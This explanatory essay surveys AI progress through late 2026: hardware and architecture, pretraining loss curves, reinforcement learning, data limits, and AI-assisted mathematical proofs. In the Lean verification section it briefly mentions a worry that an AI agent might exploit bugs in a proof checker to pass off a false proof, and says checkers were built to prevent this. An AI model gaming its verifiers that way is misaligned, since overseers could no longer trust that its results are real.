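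Gwern puts the probability of this below 25%, but argues that a company spending over $100 billion on GPUs should spend at least $100 million on insurance, such as some fast serial chips for its researchers and options to buy many more. That would also weaken the lottery a little, since researchers who have only GPUs are unlikely to discover a method that runs badly on them. Cerebras may not be enough, though. Dylan Patel doubts that its chips could serve a 10-trillion-parameter model with long inputs, because they rely on fast memory built into the processor, which is limited in size.

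### Did the transformer win on merit?

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing view, which follows the reasoning of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, that deep learning won fairly because it delivered results on large machines. Improvements also accumulate faster if everyone works on one type of chip.

Processor clock speeds have barely risen since the mid-2000s, so most of the extra speed since then has come from doing more operations at once. A method that can't be run in parallel would therefore be at a disadvantage on almost any chip that factories know how to mass-produce, even if GPUs had never been developed for video games. If an accident of hardware history did shape today's models, it explains their use of dense matrices more than their use of parallel work.

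It is also hard to name a better method that lost out because it didn't suit GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) proposes text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise or blanks and revises the whole passage over several rounds. But text-diffusion models are usually transformers, and revising many tokens at once makes better use of a GPU than writing them one at a time, so if text diffusion has fallen behind, hardware probably isn't the reason.

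Developers have also changed the transformer when they found something better that ran well on GPUs. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found growing use of hybrids, which mix ordinary attention with other kinds of layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found, in a census of released architectures, that the most common layout in 2026 keeps full attention in about one in four layers.

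The largest open example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of the state-space layer above. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each head, a unit within such a layer, compresses all the text so far into one grid of 128 by 128 numbers. An ordinary attention head that stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token would need more memory than that after 64 tokens, and more than 15,000 times as much after a million.

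A grid of fixed size can't retain every detail, so K3's other 24 layers use a form of attention that can consult any earlier token. In K3.1 Pro, released in November, these layers first select up to 2,048 earlier positions and attend only to those. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as K2 did, but that figure also includes gains from better data and training. Moonshot had to write special GPU code to make the new layers fast enough to train at this size, which a small lab with an equally good idea might not have been able to do.

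In a cleaner test, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026, *Olmo Hybrid*) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that closely matches the earlier transformer Olmo 3, except that three quarters of its layers are recurrent. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. From smaller runs, they project that the saving in tokens grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. The projection is uncertain because, at 10²² FLOP, the confidence interval for the difference in loss between the two designs includes zero.

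This result counts against Dettmers's claim that the transformer is nearly optimal, at least for transformers that use attention in every layer. The hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 on the same kind of chip, so the result also shows that the field will test and adopt a rival that fits the hardware. It can't show how many good ideas were passed over because they didn't fit.

### What architecture has been worth

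If better architectures have produced most of the past progress, neglecting a good one could mean missing a large improvement. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separates the effects of architecture and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. A recipe includes the training algorithm and its settings as well as the network's design. They trained combinations of recipes and texts with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

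At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in model recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better recipe helped about as much with old data as with new.

The scale, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is tiny by current standards. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would finish in about seven hours, and the example run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier is 2.4 million times as large. Small models also have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Dwarkesh Patel and Han themselves think the main value of better recipes has been to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use manageable, which an experiment that fits on one chip can't measure.

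Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some gains depend heavily on scale. The LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, most refinements made to the transformer after 2017 gave about the same modest gain at every size they tested.

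Their curves imply a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM when extended to the largest compute budgets of 2023. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from switching to the transformer, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. The extrapolation is very long. The largest models they trained had only 29 million parameters, and training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

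The two studies are more consistent than they appear from their headline numbers. Every recipe that Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested was a transformer, so their 3.7-fold gain came from refining one design. Gundlach and colleagues also found that such refinements gave small gains, and that the large gain came from replacing one kind of network with another.

The comparison with the LSTM is also some evidence that the transformer won on merit. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, which don't depend on how fast a chip performs them, so the transformer's lead can't simply come from running faster on GPUs. But they also say that there is little research on how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers because transformers had already won, and that extra tuning could itself be a result of the hardware lottery.

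Both studies compare methods that researchers had already published and trained, so neither can measure an architecture that nobody has developed. Those methods also had to run acceptably on the available chips. Researchers may overlook a method whose advantage grows with scale, because it can look bad in a small test. Suppose a new design needs twice as much computation as a transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but this ratio halves with every hundredfold increase in scale. It would match the transformer at 10²¹ FLOP and be four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that screened ideas at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject it. If the design also ran at a tenth of the transformer's speed on GPUs, reaching 10²¹ FLOP would take as much chip time as a transformer run of 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the size of the original test.

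## Is scale still improving the models?

Laboratories can test ideas in small runs only because loss changes fairly regularly with scale. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how training loss falls along a power law as parameters, data and computation grow, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Outsiders could check this for openly published models, but not for the leading companies' largest ones. OpenAI published its own record in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

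### What the scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to a large set of small transformers. They concluded that a developer with a growing budget should put most of the increase into a larger model and only a little into more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 fits that advice, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

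Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat a model four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation. Their fitted formula was

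loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible part. Later researchers corrected the constants but kept the form.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes a hundred times the computation, the loss is 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation brings it to 1.75, a drop about half as large as the first. So if a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year, even if the formula holds exactly.

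### The belief that pretraining had stalled

By late 2024 many people in the field thought that progress, already slow, had stopped. Sutskever told a conference that December that pretraining as people knew it would end, because the data available on the internet wasn't growing along with computing power. GPT-4.5, released two months later, seemed to confirm that progress had stalled. It cost much more than GPT-4o, but many users noticed little difference.

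OpenAI's figures suggest that this belief was partly right. Loss stayed roughly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger, and that its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So a bigger model did predict text better in 2025. OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss for the rest of that year, presumably because they cost less to run and RL was improving them quickly.

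### A steep fall in 2026

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company kept out of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the record within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

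The figure of seven needs some care because the first, slower line averages over very uneven progress. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from about 0.99 to 0.91. That line falls by only about 0.07 over more than three years, so nearly all of its fall came in a single step by early 2023, followed by a plateau. The 2026 models are improving much faster than models did during the plateau, but it isn't clear that they are improving much faster than OpenAI's models did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

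Still, if performance followed a power law and computation grew steadily, the curve would be flattening by now, but it is getting steeper. Either computation grew much faster than before, methods and data improved, or the measurement is misleading.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement is at fault. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. He also mentions a possible problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total penalty of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 950, their average losses per token are 0.90 and about 0.95. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this difference. If the newer tokens are longer, the models have improved more than the plateau suggests. But the change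 came in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall in 2026.

Another worry is that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a code test. Ivanov measured open models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice of material made little difference to his results. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted its training toward the kind of code it tests on.

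### Two years of progress at once

If the fall is real, the most consequential explanation would be that AI systems have begun to speed up research on pretraining, which would mean the indirect route is already at work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and trained a few progressively larger models on computing power it had built up but not yet used for this purpose. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

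The timing fits, since Spud appeared almost exactly where METR's line bends. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart, and outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another run. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

By a rough calculation, such a backlog would be about large enough. GPT-4's value is 0.91, and KIberblick puts the current models just under 0.8. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law and no irreducible loss, a fall from 0.91 to 0.79 takes about 17 times as much computation, or about 460 times as much if half of the 0.91 is irreducible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance.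 They imply that it halves every six to eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of 8 to 16 in two years. If computation for the largest runs had also grown fourfold per year, two years of unused growth would contribute another factor of 16. The combined factor is 128 to 256, which is far more than 17 and somewhat less than 460.

So the total improvement since GPT-4 can be explained without a new cause. Its timing is odd, but failed training runs would explain that. This makes gw's account the better default, though AI may also have helped somewhat. If gw is right, the loss curve should flatten in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas the loss should keep falling fast if AI is accelerating research.

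More data from OpenAI could settle much of this sooner. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI just trained bigger models. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods or better data, and we would still need to know who or what found them.

### Anthropic's curve

Data from Anthropic help distinguish OpenAI's own history from the state of the field. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, published the company's loss curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at Anthropic too. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

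The two curves don't show which company's models predict better. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so, as Faisal reports, only the shapes are comparable. The same model will have a lower loss on routine code than on a novel, for example, because the code is easier to predict. A fair comparison would test both companies' models on the same text, which neither company had trained on, and measure loss per character or per byte so that tokenizers didn't matter.

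Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only after they could monitor their models better. Kaplan values loss as a research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that companies would have a reason to get more out of RL instead, and pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains.

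### How much reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Those scores fit the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The method comes from the analysis of school exams, where students may have sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets it out for a mathematics index on the same scale:

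P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ the question's difficulty, aⱼ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and OpenAI achieved this gain with almost no improvement in pretraining.

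Ivanov's study of open models gives a more systematic estimate. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date, using 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year. The best open models rose by 13.3 points per year, so about half of their progress came from something other than better pretraining (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Some of the gain at equal loss may also come from open models learning from the outputs of stronger ones, which the companies with the strongest models can't do.

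### New ability or better use of old ability

Whether RL can keep adding this much depends partly on what it does to a model. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

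pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows whether the model can find the answer at all.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models, which had only had pretraining, overtook them when given many. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time, and RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the RL model averages 45% and the base model 10.5%. With 256 attempts, the RL model averages 50% and the base model 96%. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the RL models used. They concluded that RL makes good answers more frequent but doesn't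 extend what a model can do. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Large values of k can overstate a base model's ability when answers are short. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. But the result also held for programming, where guessing hardly ever produces a working program.

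A team at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion a month later in a paper called *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 RL steps, much longer than was usual in academic work, on a mixture of tasks that included logic puzzles. The training kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, which the team regularly replaced with a newer copy so that learning didn't stall. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. In mathematics, where the original was already fairly strong, extra training did less to widen the range of problems the model could solve. The original had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the experiment didn't test RL on a plain base model.

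The two results are compatible if short RL on familiar problems mostly sharpens a model, while longer RL on unfamiliar ones can do more. The dispute continued in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which presents training problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This should help with problems that a model almost never solves at first.

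The distinction between new and old ability also matters less for long tasks than it seems. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it can produce anything. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will finish 36% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but that is enough to make it useful to many people for a task where the base model was useless.

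If Yue and colleagues are closer to the truth, RL's gains depend on pretraining, and if pretraining plateaued, overall progress would eventually plateau too. The lower losses of 2026 would then be especially valuable, because each new base model would have more abilities for RL to bring out.

### When the index sped up

The ECI's history shows how RL has affected the field as a whole. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the measures: the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete. Across the three, two separate straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

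The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, which isn't how developers have been training them. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

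In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes the view that the ECI shows a second acceleration in late 2025, caused by AI agents helping to build AI. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. If the whole field had doubled its pace both times, it would now be improving four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale RL and that Anthropic got it later.

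This is a strong objection to the claim that the 2025 change shows AI speeding up its own development. It resembles gw's point about pretraining, because in both cases a curve that looks like general acceleration could come from individual companies making a known improvement at different times.

The ECI also hasn't shown a sevenfold speedup so far in 2026, despite the dramatic change in loss. In Epoch AI's list of scores, the best model had 159 points at the start of March and 166 in early September. That is 14 points per year, slightly below the rate of 16.6 that Epoch AI had measured since reasoning models appeared. Perhaps better pretraining takes time to show up after RL, or the benchmarks are too easy to measure what the newest models can do. An ECI point may also represent a different amount of ability at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

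Gains from RL may slow down too. RL began as a small share of training, so companies could increase it cheaply. If RL uses 1% of the computation for a model, a company can do 50 times as much RL and raise the total by only about half. Once RL uses half of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

### How much text is left

Pretraining also needs text, and the supply of human writing grows slowly. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

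When the text runs out depends heavily on how much of it developers use per parameter. At Hoffmann's 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer starting from the example run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growing fourfold per year would reach that in about five years. But developers train smaller models on much more text than Hoffmann advised, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers use up to 100 times as much text per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same text would suit a model with only 150 billion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the developer would reach in less than two years. A developer that runs short of text can return to larger models, but each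 answer will then cost more.

Better filtering can't replace new text indefinitely. A developer who keeps only the best pages has to train the model on them dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. This limit matters because better data produced most of the gain when they compared improvements in data and model recipes at small scale. Laboratories already use a lot of synthetic text, which models write, but Patel and Han didn't test whether it can replace human text. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but they think progress in pretraining would stall if it couldn't.

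OpenAI's record is weak evidence on this because it covers only code. Synthetic data should work best for code, since a program can run what a model writes and discard whatever fails, which isn't possible with an essay on the causes of a war. Ivanov's finding that losses on code and web text move together suggests that the problem hasn't yet appeared in open models.

### One year into Dettmers's forecast

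In December 2025 Dettmers predicted that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. The one-year estimate was wrong, since loss was falling faster at the end of 2026 than at the beginning. The two-year estimate runs until December 2027 and is still open. gw's account fits it fairly well. Dettmers expected the remaining gains from existing hardware to run out in 2026 or 2027, and a company working through two years of unused research and computation would, shortly before it slowed down, look much like OpenAI did in 2026.

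The coming year should provide a better test. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 for OpenAI's internal model to 0.69 in a little over five months. If OpenAI reaches 0.69 on schedule and the loss keeps falling through 2027, Dettmers was wrong about the timing. If the loss levels off above 0.7 despite larger training runs, he will have been about right. A pause of a few months wouldn't settle the question, because GPT-4's successors had a much longer one.

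Even a clear result would be weak evidence about superintelligence. A model can lower its loss by improving only on routine code, and loss can also rise for trivial reasons. Ivanov describes a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could be arbitrarily capable. According to KIberblick, researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026 that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the better one.

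Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would achieve 44% of the improvement still possible and bring the model close to predicting that code as well as any model could. If the floor is 0.2, the same step would achieve only 12.5%.

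## Have language models gone beyond what people can do?

In 2026, LLMs repeatedly produced mathematical results that no human had reached. This is a more direct test of ability than pretraining loss. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when OpenAI announced that an LLM had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Exactly six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

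Few people expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

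ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by less than √x × ln(x)/(8π) once x is above a few thousand. For x = 10¹², that is an error of at most 1.1 million in a count of about 38 billion.

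Claude's first known attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed but produced a useful partial result. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of the model had raised the share of zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the work involved 60 subagents and 650 failed ideas, and people contributed mostly encouragement. Anthropic says that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the argument, while Claude and another employee wrote a version for the proof checker Lean. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, saw no way to get from this result to a proof of the full hypothesis.

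Alpöge played a larger part in the November proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, which dates the work from October 6 to November 16. The proof derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians use to count the points on a curve in a finite number system. They construct a polynomial that is zero m times over at each of these points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the curve has at most d/m points. But "zero m times over" has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers.

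Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He had guided the search himself, from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

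Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They compiled the code, confirmed that its final theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and then ran the proof through several independent checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker took under half an hour to accept the full proof, which had taken almost six weeks to find.

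Two of the checkers come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he wrote one of them because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

A more ordinary risk is that the code proves something other than what its author claims. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 Lean files (13%) in a large OpenAI release in October did not state the theorem given in the accompanying paper. People therefore still need to read the statement, even when they don't read the proof.

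### A proof that nobody can explain

Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted an explanation in English, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he didn't publish it. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Several mathematicians objected to the release for this reason. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this isn't a proof, because a proof has to give people insight.

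The objection matters a great deal to mathematicians, but much less to the question of superintelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a system that could reliably establish truths too complicated for people to follow would be closer to meeting his definition.

The failed explanation is more relevant. In the same project, Claude helped produce a correct proof, which a program could check step by step, and a useless account of it, whose quality only a human reader could judge. The proof's length is also easy to measure, and it fell quickly. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A readable account is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with three AI systems,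 but it relies on thirteen statements that Rubinstein has not yet proved in ordinary mathematical prose.

Some AI proofs are easier to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October, human experts had come to understand an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis.

### Results with more and less human help

On December 2 Anthropic posted a proof only five pages long, with Claude as its author. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, such as a line through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. In a complex space of finite dimension, at least two, every operator has one. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths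 and angles still make sense. (The question excludes the zero point and the whole space, and asks for a subspace that contains its own limits.)

An internal Claude model found an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version, and three checkers accepted it. They also checked that it was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces. By this account, people contributed much less to the argument than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof.

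Language models contributed more to the work on fluids. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of a viscous fluid, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of an AI-generated solution to September 8. Williams's newsletter, Understanding AI, reported that OpenAI had spent millions on it.

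Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on related problems at the time, using a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Tao (2026) explains that the strategy adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower part of the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, and then the construction repeats.

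In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved a stronger Navier-Stokes result in which no outside force acts on the fluid. They computed a flow that approximately repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this as one of the routes that experts had expected to work. The AI helped complete a plan that people already had in outline, but it did not come up with the plan.

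*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's result of December 2 also had a human guide, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in number systems beyond the whole numbers. A team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case, and a computer checked the main theorems.

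### Cryptography

Many newer encryption systems depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These systems are secure only if certain problems about the grids are too hard even for a quantum computer to solve. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found, with proofs checked in Lean. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes an attack, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026).

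The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial running time is n^(log n), while a typical exponential one is 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, these are about 10³⁰ and 10³⁰¹ steps. The first is still far too many steps to run in practice, but it grows much more slowly as n rises. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the current US standards, though they expect the attack to improve.

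The most consequential claim came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, so there is good reason to believe it, but outsiders can't yet tell how much of the work the models did.

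### Were the ideas new?

These results refute the claim that LLMs can only recombine known solutions, because nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. The weaker claim that LLMs recombine known methods seems true of the Riemann proof, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, but it is also true of most great human proofs. Tao said in March that solving the problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Based on early descriptions, the proof looks like a new connection.

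Other results owe more to earlier work. Novaknown reports that 14 of the 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Tao tracked were in earlier papers. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a researcher who believes that AI models had absorbed a related draft of his, which had been online by accident since January 2025. If he is right, the model deserves less credit for the counterexample, though the counterexample is still correct.

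The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a clearer case of AI extending a human technique. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions from which infinitely many others follow. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained (in a remark also quoted by theHigherGeometer) that someone had to reverse-engineer Claude's curves to discover that they built on work by Elkies and a collaborator. Whether ranks have an upper limit is unknown, and finding more record curves can't prove that one exists.

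The models' ability is also hard to separate from the selection of results and the skill of the people using them. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, repeats a rumor that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get 10 solutions. A 2% success rate on open problems would still be impressive, but much less so than ten successes in a row.

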